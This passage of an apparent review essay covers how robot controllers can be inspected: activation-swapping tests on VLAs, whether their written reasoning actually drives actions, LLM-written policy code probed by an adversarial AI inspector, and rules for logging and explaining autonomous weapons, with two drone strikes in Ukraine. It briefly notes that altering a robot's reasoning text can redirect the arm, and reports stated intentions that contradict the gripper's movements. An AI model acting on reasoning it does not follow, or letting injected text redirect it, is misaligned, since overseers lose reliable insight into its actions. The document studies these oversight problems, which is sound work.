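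The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When they swapped in activations recorded during a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped in activations from the toy task and gave the block-stacking instruction, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. Without recorded activations, the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper there, even when the spot was empty.

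Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements as paths to fixed places, which would explain why the soup ended up on the floor. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote layers near the end of the action expert with recorded activations. Activations in those layers may be little more than the movement itself, and replaying a movement would take the arm to the old position. When they didn't use the recording, the real arm went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that these activations control the arm, but not that the robot normally ignores where objects are.

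### Written reasoning and what it changes

Some VLAs write sentences before acting, and these are the easiest part to inspect. In one trace, DeepThinkVLA wrote where the stove was, that its knob needed turning and that the arm was in position. People can also edit the text. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human corrections raised a robot's success rate on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

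The text is not the only route from the camera to the action. If o is what the network receives, z the written reasoning and a the action, then

π(a, z|o) = π(z|o) × π(a|z, o)

The last factor contains o as well as z, so the network can choose an action from the picture without using the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it chose the action. They point out that even text that fits both the scene and the action may be a rationalisation. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the text and check whether the action changes to match.

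Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so that only language shows which task to do. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, with 600 episodes per condition:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
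| Names the wrong object | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning text made up for more than half of the damage from a wrong instruction, so the text influences the robot. This also creates a security risk, because anyone who can alter the text can redirect the arm.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and found almost the opposite. They kept the instruction unchanged and replaced the reasoning in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of these differences was significant.

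The two results can be reconciled because the inserted text was the only input that named the right goal in Trinh and colleagues' rescue test, while the instruction already named it in Karnik and colleagues' test. Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong reasoning lowered success rates by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the other LIBERO tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. An effect that small could easily go undetected in 100 episodes. DeepThinkVLA's text therefore seems to matter mostly for which object the robot goes to, when nothing else determines that choice.

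A robot's stated intention is a poor guide to what its gripper will do next. Karnik and colleagues compared every stated intention to grasp or release with the finger movement during the next ten actions. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the text can mention a grasp long before the robot reaches the object. Movements in the opposite direction are harder to excuse. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

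Written reasoning had more effect in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion weights. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model generated text about the green light for traffic going straight and a plan to accelerate. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop.

Karnik and colleagues then built a second model, TRUST, which estimates whether Alpamayo's reasoning will be correct while Alpamayo is still writing it, and steers Alpamayo towards better wording if not. With TRUST, the share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 hardest simulated drives, statements about braking more than doubled, the total speed lost after them almost tripled, and collisions fell from 46 to 32. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so they rose from 98 to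 104 on the easier drives. The text affects how the car drives, but the safety benefit is less certain.

Foutter and colleagues found a looser connection between reasoning and driving in the Alpamayo family. An annotator compared the reasoning of two versions of a model in 200 scenes. The version with extra training to drive more accurately often drove better even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse. Models also differ in whether the text determines the action. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another VLA, GraspVLA, in which the text and the instruction gave different tasks. The robot did the task in the text 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. An overseer needs this kind of test for each model before relying on its written reasoning.

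### A policy that a language model writes as code

In the other design, the language model writes a program before the robot is put to use. It runs the program in a simulator, revises it after failures and then leaves it fixed. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a format for such programs called RALLY-Bob. "Bob" is the paper's name for the system that writes the policy.

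Each policy is a single file in the programming language Python, with a list of named actions. One policy picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate:

| Action | Complete when |
|---|---|
| acquire_bowl | The gripper holds the bowl clear of its support |
| transport_bowl | The bowl is above the plate at carrying height |
| place_bowl | The bowl is on the plate, the gripper is open and the arm is clear |

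The program starts an action only if the one before it is complete. Within each action, if-else decisions pair a check with a response. Several bowls may be in view, so the instruction identifies the right one by a landmark, such as the small dish it stands on. In simplified form, acquire_bowl chooses like this:

```
if landmark found:
    take the bowl on the landmark
else:
    take the highest bowl
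```

Someone reading these lines can predict a mistake that the robot may never have made. If something hides the dish and another bowl is on a cabinet, the robot will take that bowl instead.

Every run also produces an execution trace with the perception results, robot states, commands and selected camera images. The trace labels the branches, so the entry "on:ramekin" shows that the program found the dish and took the first branch. A trace like this is close to what the highest grades of IEEE P7001 require.

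### An inspector that is also an AI

Yoo and colleagues intended this format for another AI agent, called Alice, to read. Alice receives Bob's code and traces, looks for a weakness and proposes a scene that should make the policy fail. Bob then revises the code. The system keeps the revision only if it succeeds in at least four of five versions of the new scene, outperforms the old code there, and still succeeds in the earlier scenes on which the system checks it.

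In one task, the robot had to carry a bowl from a cabinet to a plate. The code located the plate again before carrying the bowl. If the arm couldn't reach the carrying position, the code tried again 4 cm and 8 cm lower, with the gripper at the same angle. Alice noted that the arm kept failing to reach its target and that the code had no fallback to a position within reach. She proposed moving the plate 10 cm while the arm was approaching the bowl. The policy failed in all three test runs, with three unreachable positions in each. Bob eventually fixed the problem by making the code search over gripper angles as well as heights.

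Alice can also propose related tasks, so that one program learns to handle a whole family. Success rates for RALLY-Bob policies rose in both kinds of test:

| Test | Bob alone | With Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, with changes that neither agent had seen | 65.5% | 83.2% |
| New tasks from the same families | 13.0% | 76.7% |

On a real robot arm, policies refined with Alice in simulation put a can in a box in 20 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for Bob alone. The refined policies succeeded in 14 of 20 trials when something blocked the main camera's view of the can, and in 74 of 80 trials of four new tasks. Bob alone failed all of these harder trials.

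Yoo and colleagues also tested what Alice gains from access to the code. They used ASPIRE, an existing system that writes code without a fixed format, on 12 tasks:

| Who chose the practice scenes | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random scenes) | −0.3 points |
| Alice, with traces but no code | +2.5 points |
| Alice, with traces and code | +14.8 points |

This is strong evidence that reading a policy exposes faults that watching it run does not, at least when the reader is a capable AI. The evidence that the if-else format helps is weaker. Alice raised success on changed scenes by 17.7 points for RALLY-Bob and 19.9 for ASPIRE, so the explicit decisions did not help Alice find more to improve, and RALLY-Bob's final lead came from its higher starting score. On new tasks, RALLY-Bob did beat ASPIRE in three of four families.

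A human overseer can check Alice's diagnosis in the simulator, which shows whether the proposed scene breaks the policy. There is no such check when Alice finds nothing. Alice can run at most 48 tests in each round and can build only scenes that the simulator supports. In most of the experiments, Alice and Bob were the same language model, Sonnet 5.5, so they may have had the same blind spots.

### What the code leaves unexplained

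The result of the line "if landmark found" comes from a perception tool that searches the camera images for the dish. Such tools are usually neural networks, as opaque as the patrol robot's person detector. Reading the code, simple as it is, doesn't show in what lighting or from what angle the tool will miss the dish.

In one task on another simulator, the policy refined with Alice solved some scenes that the original policy could not, and in all of them the original had targeted the wrong object. Alice can investigate such cases with a function that runs only the perception calls and returns their results with confidence scores. But Alice receives the same camera images as the robot, not the true positions from the simulator. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected perception error can also mislead Alice, and that refinement never changes the perception tools.

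The opaque part of the program is at least smaller, and it is confined to a named tool. The tool returns the dish's position and the trace records it, so an investigator can compare it with the camera image. A VLA has no separate step for finding the dish before it starts moving the arm.

RALLY-Bob's programs also outperformed VLAs when researchers changed the scene. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera position, the programs succeeded in 90.5% of runs with Alice's help, compared with 69.6% for the best VLA that Yoo and colleagues list. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because each one handled a single task and the VLA results come from other teams' tests.

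Fixing the program in advance makes robots less successful at harder tasks. On ten tasks that included folding clothes and organising a table, RALLY-Bob succeeded 46.2% of the time. A system that called the language model GPT-6 Astra while the robot was working succeeded 58.8% of the time, at about eight times the price. If developers choose the more successful system, people may no longer be able to read its decisions in a program before the robot starts.

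### What a person could predict

Suppose someone moves the basket just before a robot puts the soup in it. With a VLA, the pixel map will probably highlight the basket whether the robot is going to drop the soup there or at the basket's old position, and the written reasoning may well be "place the soup in the basket" in both cases. The feature monitor might raise an alarm, but in simulation it typically did so ten steps after a failure had begun. With a program, a person can check beforehand whether the code makes the robot measure the basket's position again after picking up the soup. If it doesn't, the robot will go to the old position.

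To make that prediction, someone has to read the right lines and consider that the basket might be moved. In the capture-the-flag experiments, people judged much shorter sets of rules correctly only 45% of the time, and they mostly approved the faulty ones. Named actions and simple branches may be easier to follow than temporal logic, but Yoo and colleagues tested them only on an AI.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can use a VLA's pixel maps, features or written reasoning to predict what it will do, or use a program written by a language model to predict what the robot running it will do. The closest study is *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), in which people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation by a language model. With these explanations, their odds of being right were 4 to 18 times as high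 as with two other kinds of automatic explanation or none, and about the same as with explanations by human experts. But the agent was neither a VLA nor a program written by a language model, and people predicted only its next action, not how it would behave if the scene changed.

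## What rules for weapons and civilian robots require to be inspectable

Anyone investigating a robot depends on what its maker recorded, whether by choice or because a rule required it. Some of these rules are binding and others are voluntary, and they serve different people. For example, UN rules for automated cars help investigators find out whether a person or the system was driving, while the US military's directive on autonomous weapons mainly serves testers and operators.

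| Text | Who must be able to see | When | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard | Users, bystanders, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | Before, during and after use | Levels 0 to 5 for each audience |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for cars with automated lane keeping in countries that apply it | Investigators and authorities | After a crash or traffic offence | Who was driving, and when the system asked for help or took emergency action |
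| EU AI Act, for high-risk civilian systems | The maker, the organisation using the system, and regulators | During use, with logs available for at least six months | Events that help to identify risks |
| US Directive 3000.09, for the US military | Testers, senior officials and operators | Before development and fielding; for operators, during use | Test results and design documents; a readable status display |
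| UN expert group's report of September 2026, not binding | Mainly commanders and operators | Before and during use | Enough for people to understand the weapon's use and likely effects |

### Cars and other civilian robots

IEEE 7001 is the final version of the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described in 2021. It has a separate scale of transparency levels for each audience. For users, level 1 requires little more than a clear manual with examples. Level 3 requires the robot to be able to answer "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires it to be able to answer "what would you do if...?"

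With level 3, a guard could learn why the patrol robot hadn't called anyone about an intruder, but only after the intruder had gone. With level 4, the guard could ask beforehand what the robot would do if it saw an intruder when its battery was at 15%, and would find the fault if the robot answered correctly. But the standard doesn't specify which level a given robot needs, so a maker can choose a low one.

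Regulation No. 157 is narrower and stricter. It requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving to record when the automated system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrode it. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. These records are enough to resolve a dispute over whether the car or the driver was in control.

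The recorder would have explained little about the Tempe crash. It would have shown that the operator took the wheel just before impact, but not how the software's labels for Elaine Herzberg changed. Some of those changes also came too close together for the recorder's clock, which counts whole seconds, to tell them apart. Many cars also carry a crash recorder that stores speed and braking for the last few seconds before a crash, but it does not store labels or predicted paths either.

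The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that makers and users can spot risks and monitor the system's operation. It leaves a robot's maker to decide which events to log for these purposes. People overseeing the system must also be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to stop it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, in some cases until August 2028. The Act exempts military systems and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws.

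### The US directive

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

Most of the directive's detail concerns testing. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changing its software. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2025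 also requires the department to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

Operators get an interface that trained people can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear ways to switch functions on and off. In the SAT model, status is Level 1 information. A display that showed only a missile symbol, as the Patriot crews' did in 2003, might well meet these requirements.

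The directive also applies the department's AI principles, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". This mostly means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data sources, methods and documentation. The requirement concerns how the weapon was built. The directive does not require a reason for each choice of target, and it does not list any data that the weapon must record.

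### "Explainable" at the UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have states make sure that people understand what a lethal autonomous weapon can and cannot do, by testing it, including in realistic simulations, and by training commanders and operators. States would also have to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and have internal procedures for investigating possible violations of the law. The draft does not require the weapon to be explainable or to record anything.

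Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft went further and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wanted to keep this paragraph because the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks. A commander can't obey that prohibition without being able to anticipate and limit what the weapon will do.

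In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session in the group's final week, delegates argued over terms such as predictability, explainability and traceability. Spain called these three cornerstones of compliance with the law. Australia pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings and wanted to put a word such as "adequately" in front of them. The United Kingdom objected to "traceable", which some delegates seemed to read as tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. Engineers usually use it to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output can be reconstructed. The UK preferred to mention only explainability, and only towards the people who decide on developing and using the weapon, which would leave out accident investigators.

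The next day the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revised draft that would require states to ensure only that the weapon can be understood. He had changed the text because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", according to another United Nations transcript. This is a large concession, because a tester can check whether commanders understand a weapon by asking them what it will do in various situations, but a good manual might be enough to show that they *can* understand it. The rules in the capture-the-flag experiments were also understandable in this sense, yet people misjudged them more often than not.

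According to the United Nations transcript of the following session, Chile complained that explainability no longer ranked with the other three terms. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The summary by In den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though one that does not fully reflect the progress made.

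The negotiations have not begun. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference in November. Member states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Either country can still veto a binding rule on explainability within the convention.

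### Two drone strikes in Ukraine

Autonomous drones have killed people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarises press accounts of two attacks while arguing for a treaty.

The first took place near Bakhmut about two years before it became widely known in 2026. Ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the policy was roughly "attack whatever you recognise in this area". Anyone can understand that rule, but whether it is lawful depends on who is in the area and how well the software can tell a soldier from a farmer or from a soldier who is surrendering.

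In the second attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

The chip shows that the drone could run a neural network on board, but not which one, what its makers had trained it on or what the drone's camera captured that day. If the drone's memory survived and was not encrypted, investigators might also recover the program and the network's weights. They could then test the network on pictures of tanks, houses and people to see how it labelled them. But they could not replay the last seconds of the flight without the camera images, which the drone may never have saved.

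They would need those images because there are at least three possible explanations for the crash:

- The network mistook the building, or something near it, for a propane tank and flew at it.
- The network recognised the right tank, but the flight software did not climb enough to clear the building.
- The drone had the wrong position and did not expect a building there.

The phrase "failed to clear a building" suggests the second or third. If so, an investigator would need to know what each part of the software was doing, as in Tempe, because even a perfect explanation of how the network recognises propane tanks would not explain why three people died.

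### What each rule would have asked of the July drone

Neither of the two binding sets of civilian rules would have applied to the drone, because one covers cars and the other, the EU AI Act, exempts weapons. Once the Act's duties apply, a warehouse robot in Europe may have to keep better records than a drone carrying explosives. If the maker had voluntarily met the higher grades for investigators in IEEE 7001, investigators could probably have used the log to tell the three explanations apart, provided the recorder survived the blast.

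If the drone had been American, Directive 3000.09 would have required realistic tests, which should have included flying over buildings. It would also have required the drone to operate within the intended time and area, though the gas station was presumably inside that area. The operator's display would have been little help after launch because there was no link to the drone.

It is less clear whether the drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN group's report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. On the last day, the chair said on record that this covers a weapon that chooses among a category of targets, but may not cover one sent against a specific group that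 people have picked. "Propane tanks at a gas station" could describe either a category or a specific group. If the operators had marked the tanks of one particular station on a map, Russia could argue that people had selected the target. If the drone was programmed to look for propane tanks, it selected them itself. Investigators would need the mission file to tell which happened.

Inspecting a decision is harder when several machines share the work. EJIL: Talk! describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks, with roles that change with the situation. Nobody can say in advance which machines will make up the weapon. A log from the machine that attacked would record only the last step of the decision.

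### Does lawful use require an explanation?

The law obliges an attacker to verify targets and take precautions against harming civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that an attacker using a machine-learning weapon can't meet this obligation, because the weapon's choices "cannot be fully predicted or explained ahead of time". If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can check what its sensors detected, even afterwards.

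The word "fully" weakens this argument, because no weapon is fully predictable. An artillery crew can't tell where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells scatter at that range, and the law allows them to fire if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Singapore made a similar point in a session on human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Legality depends on what an attacker expects a weapon to do, and does not require perfect prediction. Israel added that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, settings and mission planning, without supervising it continuously. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue existing law is enough.

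Utrecht University, also speaking for an Asia-Pacific institute for law and security, took a position between the two. It accepted that treaties do not list predictability as a separate requirement. But before attacking, a commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and cannot do so without some idea of the weapon's effects. On this view, which seems right, the law requires prediction, and an explanation is useful before an attack only as far as it improves the prediction.

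The question is then whether testing predicts well enough. If a drone passes 3,000 independent tests without attacking a wrong target, testers can be 95% confident that it attacks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts under those conditions, which would be more than most armies know about their soldiers. But a network's mistakes can depend on anything in the picture, whereas a shell's scatter depends on a few measurable things, such as range and wind. Moving the objects slightly made some robot arms fail completely, and an enemy will change the scene on purpose. States that rely on testing should therefore want demanding tests. Yet Utrecht warned that the draft had dropped "variable" from its description of the environments in which states should test, which could let them test in only a narrow range of conditions.

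The case for requiring explanations is weaker, because pixel maps and written reasoning have not yet been shown to help people predict what a controller will do. A strict explainability requirement would rule out most neural networks for choosing targets. Under a loose one, a manufacturer could comply by supplying a highlighted picture of a tank, which would give inspectors little help in predicting what the network will do when the tank is next to a school.

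Limits on use look more promising than either, because they leave fewer situations in which anyone has to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to ban those that target people. The first limit would have ruled out propane tanks at a gas station as targets, without anyone having to inspect the network. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) suggests a similar limit based on location. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where a child by the roadside might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

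These limits still depend partly on the software. A rule that allows attacks only on tanks fails if the network mistakes a tractor for a tank. A limit on area is more reliable because it requires only a correct position. But a drone that navigates by camera when satellite navigation is jammed can get its position wrong too.

Ramos's experience shows the risk of relying on people's explanations. In 2009 his snipers and machine gunners both reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio messages were consistent with their reports. He gave the order to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He could have explained every step of the decision beforehand and would still have been wrong. The explanation was useful afterwards, because he could tell his commander at once whose decision it was.

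Testing can't replace an explanation of the controller's decision when investigators examine a strike. A failure rate of one in 1,000 doesn't show why a particular drone hit a building, whether the cause was a software fault or a reckless order, or whether the next drone will do the same. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution. An explanation would not remove that obstacle, but it could show that the deaths were foreseeable.

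### What logs and disclosure give away

Armies have reasons to keep such records short. A drone that explodes on its target often leaves wreckage in enemy hands. A readable log could reveal where the drone was launched, how it navigates and the confidence score required for an attack. Losing the network's weights is worse, because the enemy can test decoys and camouflage against the network until something works. Encryption reduces the risk, but it also prevents the other side's investigators from reading the log.

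Storage is a smaller obstacle. If a drone makes ten decisions a second during a ten-minute flight and stores 50 bytes for each, enough for a label, a confidence score and a position, the whole log takes up 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Compressed video of the same flight, at 5 megabits a second, takes up 375 megabytes. If the drone hit a building, the log could show whether it was heading for something it had labelled a tank, but investigators would need the video to check whether the label was right. Sending either record by radio during the flight would keep the data safe from the explosion, but it would help the enemy locate the drone, and jamming would stop the transmission.

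Utrecht proposed a modest rule for the UN text: states should keep records "such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon functioned. The next day, the chair instead cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", and his later summary of the adopted report does not mention logs. Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

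The unit that launches a drone can keep some of the most useful records at the launch site: a copy of the drone's software and model weights, the mission file, the map and the test results. Records kept there add nothing to the drone's load, and the enemy can't recover them from the wreckage. With these files and the weather that day, an investigator could simulate the July drone's flight towards the same building a few hundred times. If the drone hit the building in most runs, that would be strong evidence of a fault that its makers could have found before launch.

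Russian investigators could do this if the unit kept the files. The December draft called only for internal investigations, so even if it had been binding, the Ukrainian side would have had just the wreckage to examine.
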